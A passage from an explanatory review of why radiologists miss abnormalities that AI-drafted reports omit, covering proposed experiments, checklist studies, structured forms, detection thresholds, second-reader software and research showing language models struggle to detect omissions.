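This calculation assumes that radiologists find half of the abnormalities that the template omits. They probably find more, because they know the template wasn't written about a specific patient, so the template would do better in the comparison. Researchers therefore need a separate catch rate for each kind of draft.

### An experiment that separates the two effects

An experiment could separate whether radiologists miss a finding because the draft lists another one or because its omission from the draft reassures them that it is absent. Every X-ray might show an obvious pleural effusion and a small pneumothorax that unaided radiologists often miss. Each radiologist would read each X-ray once, with one of three starting points chosen at random: no draft, a draft that lists no findings, or a draft that lists only the effusion. The researchers would tell the radiologists that the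 drafting software checks for both conditions.

The results might look like this:

| Starting point | Pneumothoraces found (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| No draft | 75% |
| Draft that lists nothing | 60% |
| Draft that lists only the effusion | 50% |

The drop from 75% to 60% would measure the effect of reassurance from a draft that does not report a pneumothorax. The further drop to 50% would measure the added effect of listing the effusion. The two drafts must treat the pneumothorax the same way, with either "No pneumothorax" or no mention of it in both, because a difference in wording could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of listing the effusion.

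A draft that lists nothing also misses the effusion. A radiologist who sees an obvious effusion will realise that the software has failed and may search more carefully for other omissions. The experiment would then underestimate reassurance. It would also overestimate the pull of the listed effusion, because part of the second drop would come from radiologists trusting a draft that correctly listed the effusion.

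Adding X-rays that show only a pneumothorax would help with the first problem. An empty draft for these X-rays contains no obvious mistake to warn the radiologist, so comparing it with no draft gives a better estimate of how much an empty draft reassures radiologists. To help with the second problem, researchers could give some radiologists a note of the effusion from software that the radiologists know checks only for effusions. That note would not reassure them about a pneumothorax.

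The experiment would also need X-rays without a pneumothorax, because only a count of false reports of a pneumothorax can show whether radiologists have become less accurate or just more cautious. Most of the other drafts should be correct, so that the radiologists trust the software about as much as they would in ordinary work.

A pilot like Acosta's would be far too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50%, researchers need about 385 readings for each starting point, if the readings are independent. Twenty radiologists who each read 60 X-rays with both abnormalities, 20 from each starting point, would provide 400 readings per starting point. These numbers don't include the correct drafts or the additional X-rays.

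The same radiologists could also read some X-rays with an invented finding in the draft, such as consolidation in a clear lobe. Other radiologists would read those X-rays without a draft, to measure how often people report consolidation from the image alone. The researchers could then compare extra misses per omitted finding with extra false reports per invented one. They should use several abnormalities of each kind, from obvious to barely visible, because comparing one faint pneumothorax with one implausible consolidation could by itself produce a large difference between the two rates.

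## Which changes to the draft, the reading order or the checking help readers find what is missing?

When a radiologist misses an abnormality that the draft omits, they may never have looked at it, may have looked without recognising it, or may have dismissed it because the software did not report it. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others. Checklists are aimed mainly at the first, and have been directly tested against satisfaction of search twice.

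### Checklists

The idea of using checklists came from a study in which Berbaum and colleagues asked radiologists to describe their search aloud. Unexpectedly, adding a nodule no longer reduced the area under the ROC curve for other abnormalities. The team suspected that the radiologists had made up informal checklists to help them talk, and that these had prevented the drop.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues gave a written checklist to 20 radiologists who had not taken part in the earlier studies (*Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, 2006; SOS stands for satisfaction of search). The checklist followed the order in which the earlier group had most often searched, starting with an overall impression of the X-ray and then the lungs. The radiologists read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule.

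With the checklist, the nodule did not reduce accuracy for the other abnormalities. But the average area under the curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the radiologists who had talked aloud about the same X-rays (p < 0.001). The team concluded that its results did not justify recommending a checklist. According to AuntMinnie, 18 of the 20 radiologists found it tedious and time-consuming. The half who said they would consider using one were less accurate than the rest (0.64 against 0.71).

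The comparison is between two different groups of radiologists, and neither group read the X-rays in the ordinary way. In Berbaum and Caldwell's CAD experiment, readers without a checklist also averaged 0.68 on X-rays with no added nodule. If the images were comparable, the checklist may have left accuracy unchanged, and talking aloud may have raised it.

Later accounts of the trial are confusing. AuntMinnie quotes the team as writing that a checklist "fails to prevent the SOS effect", although the abstract reports no such effect when radiologists used one. The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues states that checklists "did affect SSM [subsequent search miss] error rates". The word "not" seems to be missing, because the sentence contrasts this result with a kind of search in which checklists can help.

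Radiologists had to look away from the images to use the written checklist, so Berbaum's group later tried a spoken one. In the 2015 experiment, adding nodules had made radiologists reluctant to report other abnormalities. *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* reports that the spoken checklist did not prevent this.

A checklist can direct a radiologist to the edge of the lung, but it cannot make a faint pneumothorax easier to recognise or give the radiologist a reason to be less cautious about reporting one. When a chest X-ray showed a nodule, radiologists had usually looked at the other abnormalities they missed, so telling them where to look may have added little.

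People without an established routine may benefit more from a checklist. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, students with a checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays that showed several, compared with 41.9% for students without one (p = 0.04). The checklist made no significant difference on X-rays with one abnormality or none. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (2026), a checklist did not significantly help 31 paediatricians detect dangerous abnormalities on children's heart tracings.

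The best result comes from a task that resembles reviewing a draft. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists checked radiotherapy plans that software had generated, some of which contained errors. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one designed for such plans (p = 0.02). All eight worked without the checklist first, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a second test with separate groups, trainees caught 53% of errors without a checklist and 70% with one (p = 0.08).

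The physicists may have benefited more than the radiologists because an item on a plan checklist can name a single setting to verify, whereas "lungs" on Berbaum's checklist names a large area to search. A checklist for AI drafts could be similarly specific by naming what the software cannot detect. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* describes a checklist for people who read bone and joint X-rays with AI. It prompts them to search the whole image and consider what the AI cannot assess. If the software does not check for pneumothorax, such a prompt would directly remove the false reassurance of a draft that doesn't mention one.

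### Reading the images before the draft

Radiologists who look at the images before the draft can search without being reassured by what it leaves out. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review by Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), recommends looking at the images before earlier reports for much the same reason. It also advises surveying the whole examination before concentrating on the main finding, then deliberately searching again. This advice is based on how the errors seem to arise, and the review did not test it.

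Telling radiologists to look at the images before the draft is probably not enough. Alberdi's team told the mammography readers in its CAD experiment to examine the films before the software's printout, but these readers still detected less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without CAD. They may have looked only briefly at first because they knew the printout was coming, or dropped a suspicion when they saw no mark.

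A stricter version would hide the draft until the radiologist had recorded a list of findings. The software could then show where the list and the draft disagree. If the radiologist had recorded a pneumothorax that the draft omitted, they would have to delete it to agree with the draft. Reversals would still be possible. Readers in Song's study recorded a diagnosis before they saw the language model's suggestion, and some still accepted wrong suggestions.

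Even if it worked perfectly, reading the images before the draft could prevent only the misses that the draft causes. In the earlier example, 30 of the 60 omitted findings were still missing after signing. The draft accounted for 15 of those, so reading the images first could recover at most 15. Radiologists could also still miss findings because of ordinary satisfaction of search.

The main drawback of recording findings before seeing the draft is that it loses some of the time the draft would save. Part of a draft's appeal is that the radiologist doesn't have to start from nothing.

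A second list of findings can help radiologists detect more, and hiding the draft permanently would lose that benefit. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, four radiologists read lung-screening CTs either unaided or with nodules already marked by radiographers, the staff who take the scans. Average sensitivity was 77.5% unaided and 90.8% with the marks. The radiologist with the lowest unaided sensitivity improved from 62% to 85%, while the one with the highest barely changed. False positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. The marks came from people, and the study only compared reading with and without them, so its results don't establish whether radiologists should see them before or after their own search.

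### A form that asks about every region

A form can make it easier to see when the draft leaves something out. If the form has a line for pneumothorax and the software leaves it blank, the radiologist sees a gap to fill, whereas free text has no blank line to show that a sentence is missing.

In the Aachen experiment, novices using the empty form missed fewer findings but reported more false ones, while more experienced residents missed more findings. Readers also neglected areas that had no line on the form, such as the lung apices. Adding lines for those areas might lead readers to check them, but Khoobi's team did not test this.

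The form's initial contents probably matter too. Because the Aachen form defaults to normal, a reader could leave a false normal statement in place by doing nothing. A blank line for each region that the radiologist must complete before signing would require a decision about that region. But a busy radiologist could soon learn to click "normal" down the whole column, producing an electronic version of the "mindless litany" that radiologists were complaining about in 1983.

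A checklist template for reporting CT scans of the face did not reduce missed findings among radiology residents, according to AuntMinnie's *Checklist structured reporting macros don't benefit radiology residents*. A team at Beth Israel Medical Center in New York introduced the template in two residency programmes and counted the abnormalities that residents missed in the year before the change and the six months after it. Changes in the residents or their cases could have affected the comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more complete form produces a more complete search.

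### Hiding findings that the radiologist has confirmed

In letter-search experiments, people missed fewer targets when the ones they had already found were removed. Hiding confirmed findings in a draft report might also reduce misses, but this is only an inference from those experiments.

The simplest version would hide each sentence once the radiologist had confirmed it. For example, "Small left pleural effusion" would disappear and return when the radiologist was ready to proofread the whole report. This should help if rereading the sentence keeps reminding the radiologist of the effusion.

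However, removing the text would leave the effusion visible on the X-ray, so it is a weaker change than removing a target from a letter display. Covering the effusion on the image would be closer to removing a target, but it could also hide a second abnormality in the same place, such as a lung tumour behind the fluid. The radiologist would have to uncover the area again to check it.

Neither version would do much to reduce the reassurance a radiologist gets from the draft. A radiologist who has read the draft still knows that it did not mention a pneumothorax, even if the sentence about the effusion is hidden.

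### Setting the software to miss less

Detection software usually calculates a score for each possible finding and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer real findings out of the draft but adds more false ones. This would be worthwhile if radiologists delete false findings more reliably than they add missing ones.

Suppose a set of drafts omits 100 findings and radiologists catch half of these omissions, leaving 50 in the signed reports. If a lower threshold for listing findings reduces the omissions to 60 and the catch rate stays the same, 30 remain after signing. That is 20 fewer errors, provided radiologists keep the 40 findings that the drafts now list. If radiologists catch 80% of invented findings, adding 100 of them to the drafts would leave 20 in the signed reports and cancel the gain. The lower threshold therefore breaks even at 2.5 extra inventions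 for each omission it removes from the drafts.

The catch rates may not stay the same, though. When software misses less, radiologists have better reason to trust that its drafts are complete, so they may catch fewer of the remaining omissions. In this example, the catch rate would have to fall from 50% to below 17% for more findings to be missing from the signed reports than at the old threshold. Extra false marks can also distract readers from unmarked abnormalities, as they seem to have done in Poller's mammography experiment.

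These figures are hypothetical, and the argument for a lower threshold depends on a difference in catch rates that nobody has measured for drafted radiology reports. If radiologists catch omissions and invented findings equally often, avoiding one omission justifies only one extra invented finding. The errors also differ in harm, because a missed pneumothorax can matter far more than an invented patch of atelectasis.

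### A second program that reads the images after signing

A hospital can also keep the first reading unchanged and use software to check the signed report. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues tested a commercial system on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals (*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, 2024). One program looked for abnormalities on the image, and another extracted the findings from the radiologist's report. The system flagged a case when the first program detected a potentially important finding that the second did not find in the report.

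The software flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed them all and kept 47. Radiologists at the two hospitals confirmed a clinically relevant missed finding in 35 of those, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. For most of the other 12, they thought the finding was uncertain or already knew about it from earlier images.

The system therefore raised about 151 flags for each confirmed finding. The ratio varied widely by type of finding:

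| Finding | Flags | Confirmed missed findings | Flags per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule or mass | 3,869 | 25 | 155 |
| Consolidation | 1,757 | 4 | 439 |
| Pneumothorax | 169 | 6 | 28 |
| Misplaced device | 25 | 0 | – |

(Some X-rays had more than one flag.) All six missed pneumothoraces were small and at the top of the lung, one of the areas that readers of the Aachen form neglected.

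The company's radiologist reviewed the flags in less than five hours, or about three seconds per flag. That is under nine minutes for each confirmed finding. A person who dismisses 99% of flags at this speed may also dismiss some real findings, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

The 0.1% is a minimum for the rate at which radiologists miss findings, because nobody rechecked the flags that the company's radiologist dismissed or the 19,815 X-rays that the system did not flag. Topff and colleagues also counted only findings whose omission could harm the patient. They cite a study that found relevant missed abnormalities on 2.4% of chest X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, with nearly six false positives for each one.

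Narrowing the task can greatly reduce false alerts. In another study cited by Topff's team, software compared emergency CT scans with their reports and looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists added a correction to 34 of the reports. The narrower task is probably not the only reason false alerts were so few, because CT also shows nodules more clearly than a flat X-ray does.

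Many of the false alerts in the Dutch study arose when the software made its comparison with the report text. In a sample of a tenth of the flagged reports, 17.8% used vague terms such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to a specific finding. Reports that start from a structured draft should be easier to compare.

Checking reports after signing keeps the software from influencing the first reading. But the radiologists in this study did not start from AI drafts. If the same image program wrote the draft and later checked the signed report, it would probably miss the same pneumothorax both times. The system also excluded X-rays taken from front to back, the usual view at the bedside, where a pneumothorax can be especially hard to identify.

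### Why a checker that sees only the text is not enough

A language model can find some errors from the report text alone. The system in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) checked 638 CT reports for contradictions between the findings and the impression, and for anatomy that did not fit the patient's sex. But suppose two patients have identical reports that mention only a small left effusion, and one of them also has a pneumothorax. A model given only the text receives the same input for both patients, so it cannot tell which report is missing the pneumothorax.

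Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, built a test from two real reports and two sets of scores from a program that looks for nine findings on chest X-rays. One report mentioned a finding as present and the other did not. One set had a high score for that finding and the other a low one. They paired each report with each set, which gave two consistent pairs and two inconsistent ones. A checker that sees only the report must give the same answer for both pairs that contain that report, so it can be right only half the time.

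Given both the scores and the report, a small language model trained for the task classified 98.5% of 524 pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a simple program that searched for keywords and words such as "no" or "possible". On omissions, including false normal statements, the two were almost equal, at 97.4% and 98.2%. The language model did better on other cases, such as reports that described a finding as uncertain.

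It can thus be easy to notice that a report omits something once a checker has a list of what is on the image, but producing that list is difficult. This test did not examine whether the image program was right, because the correct answers depended on the program's scores. It also used only clearly high or low scores for the finding, paired reports with other patients' images, and took the correct answers from automatic rules instead of radiologists.

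### Language models also miss omissions when they have the source

A language model may not notice what is missing from a text even when it has the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

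The best model achieved an average F1 of 71% at finding deletions. When the researchers instead inserted unrelated lines into poems and code, three models found them almost perfectly in the poems and scored at least 86% on the code. Those models scored 56.9% lower on average on deletions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist, but the gap is striking because a person with both versions could compare them line by line.

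Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate the parts of a text to each other. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. When the team put a marker at each deletion, performance rose by 35.7% on average. This supports the explanation, although the marker also shows where the answer is.

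Fox and colleagues looked for the same weakness in language models that check AI-written notes against transcripts of medical consultations. Fox works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation. The team created some notes with one missing fact and others with one false or altered statement, and paired each with a correct version. They then measured how often a model gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

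Eight designs of automated checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on false content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The designs differed in whether they asked about completeness, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. Composo's own commercial checker scored 0.52 on omissions. Neither rewording the instructions nor having software search for better ones produced a usable detector. Biro's experiment with physicians suggests that people may not share this weakness.

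Detection improved when the researchers replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of smaller ones. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each one.
3. The checker decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
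4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

Giving one model a single long prompt to list the facts and then check them also worked, provided the model was allowed to reason before answering. The table compares both methods with the best of the eight designs.

| Method | Score on omissions | Score on false content | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
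|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single long prompt | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps cost about $0.45 per note and identify the missing fact, so a clinician can check it at once. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much and detects more omissions, but it gives only a score. The separate steps detected 39.7% of omissions of critical facts, and the single prompt detected 58.9%. Across all omissions, both methods missed most of the notes that had one.

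The list explains only part of the improvement. In a comparison on a smaller set of notes, giving an ordinary checker the list raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. The verdicts also shouldn't be averaged into one score, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. Correct notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

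The step-by-step method is worse at noticing false content, because an invented statement does not remove any fact on the list. A hospital that used it would need another checker for invented statements. The method also flagged none of the 57 notes in which the deleted fact was fully restated elsewhere.

Performance on constructed notes did not carry over directly to real ones. In a set of 261 notes from commercial products, the step-by-step method flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those notes may have contained omissions that the audit had missed. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it detected 32.2% of notes with a verified omission and flagged 5.2% of the others.

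### The list that radiology would need

For a consultation, the transcript supplies the facts to check. To use the same procedure in radiology, the software would need a list of findings from the image, made independently of the draft. If the drafting software made the list, a pneumothorax missing from the draft would also be missing from the list.

Existing radiology reports are a poor substitute for a complete list of findings. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-examined chest X-rays from a large public collection and looked for three findings. When at least one of them thought the heart was enlarged, 43.8% of the original reports did not mention it. Some of those hearts may have been borderline, since one radiologist's "probably" was enough to count. Even so, a checker that treats such reports as complete will accept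 many omissions, and an image program trained on them may learn to omit the same findings.

Software can also try to judge a report from the image, without a radiologist's report for comparison. *RadRef* (2026) tested this on 100 chest X-rays by ranking an AI report against the original report for each one. Its ranking matched the one implied by radiologists' error counts on 63% of the X-rays, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This is too unreliable to decide whether a particular draft is complete.

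A second image program could supply the list, as in the Dutch study, but its overall accuracy would not show how many of the draft's omissions it would find. Suppose the drafting software misses 10 of 100 pneumothoraces, and a second program also misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, the second program should find about nine of the ten that the draft omitted. If both tend to miss the same faint ones, it might find only four or five. A hospital should therefore test the second program on findings that the hospital's drafts have omitted, and use local images and reports to set the program's threshold.

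The radiologist can also supply the list by recording findings before seeing the draft. This makes reading the images first more useful, because software can then check each recorded finding against the final report and flag any that are missing. This check cannot catch an abnormality that the radiologist never noticed, so the second image program would still help.

The radiologist has to decide whether each alert is right, whatever the source of the list. Cheng and colleagues propose running their checker on images paired with their own reports, having radiologists judge its alerts, and measuring whether the alerts help clinicians correct more errors. Even an accurate alert could fail to prompt a correction if radiologists have become used to dismissing 150 others.
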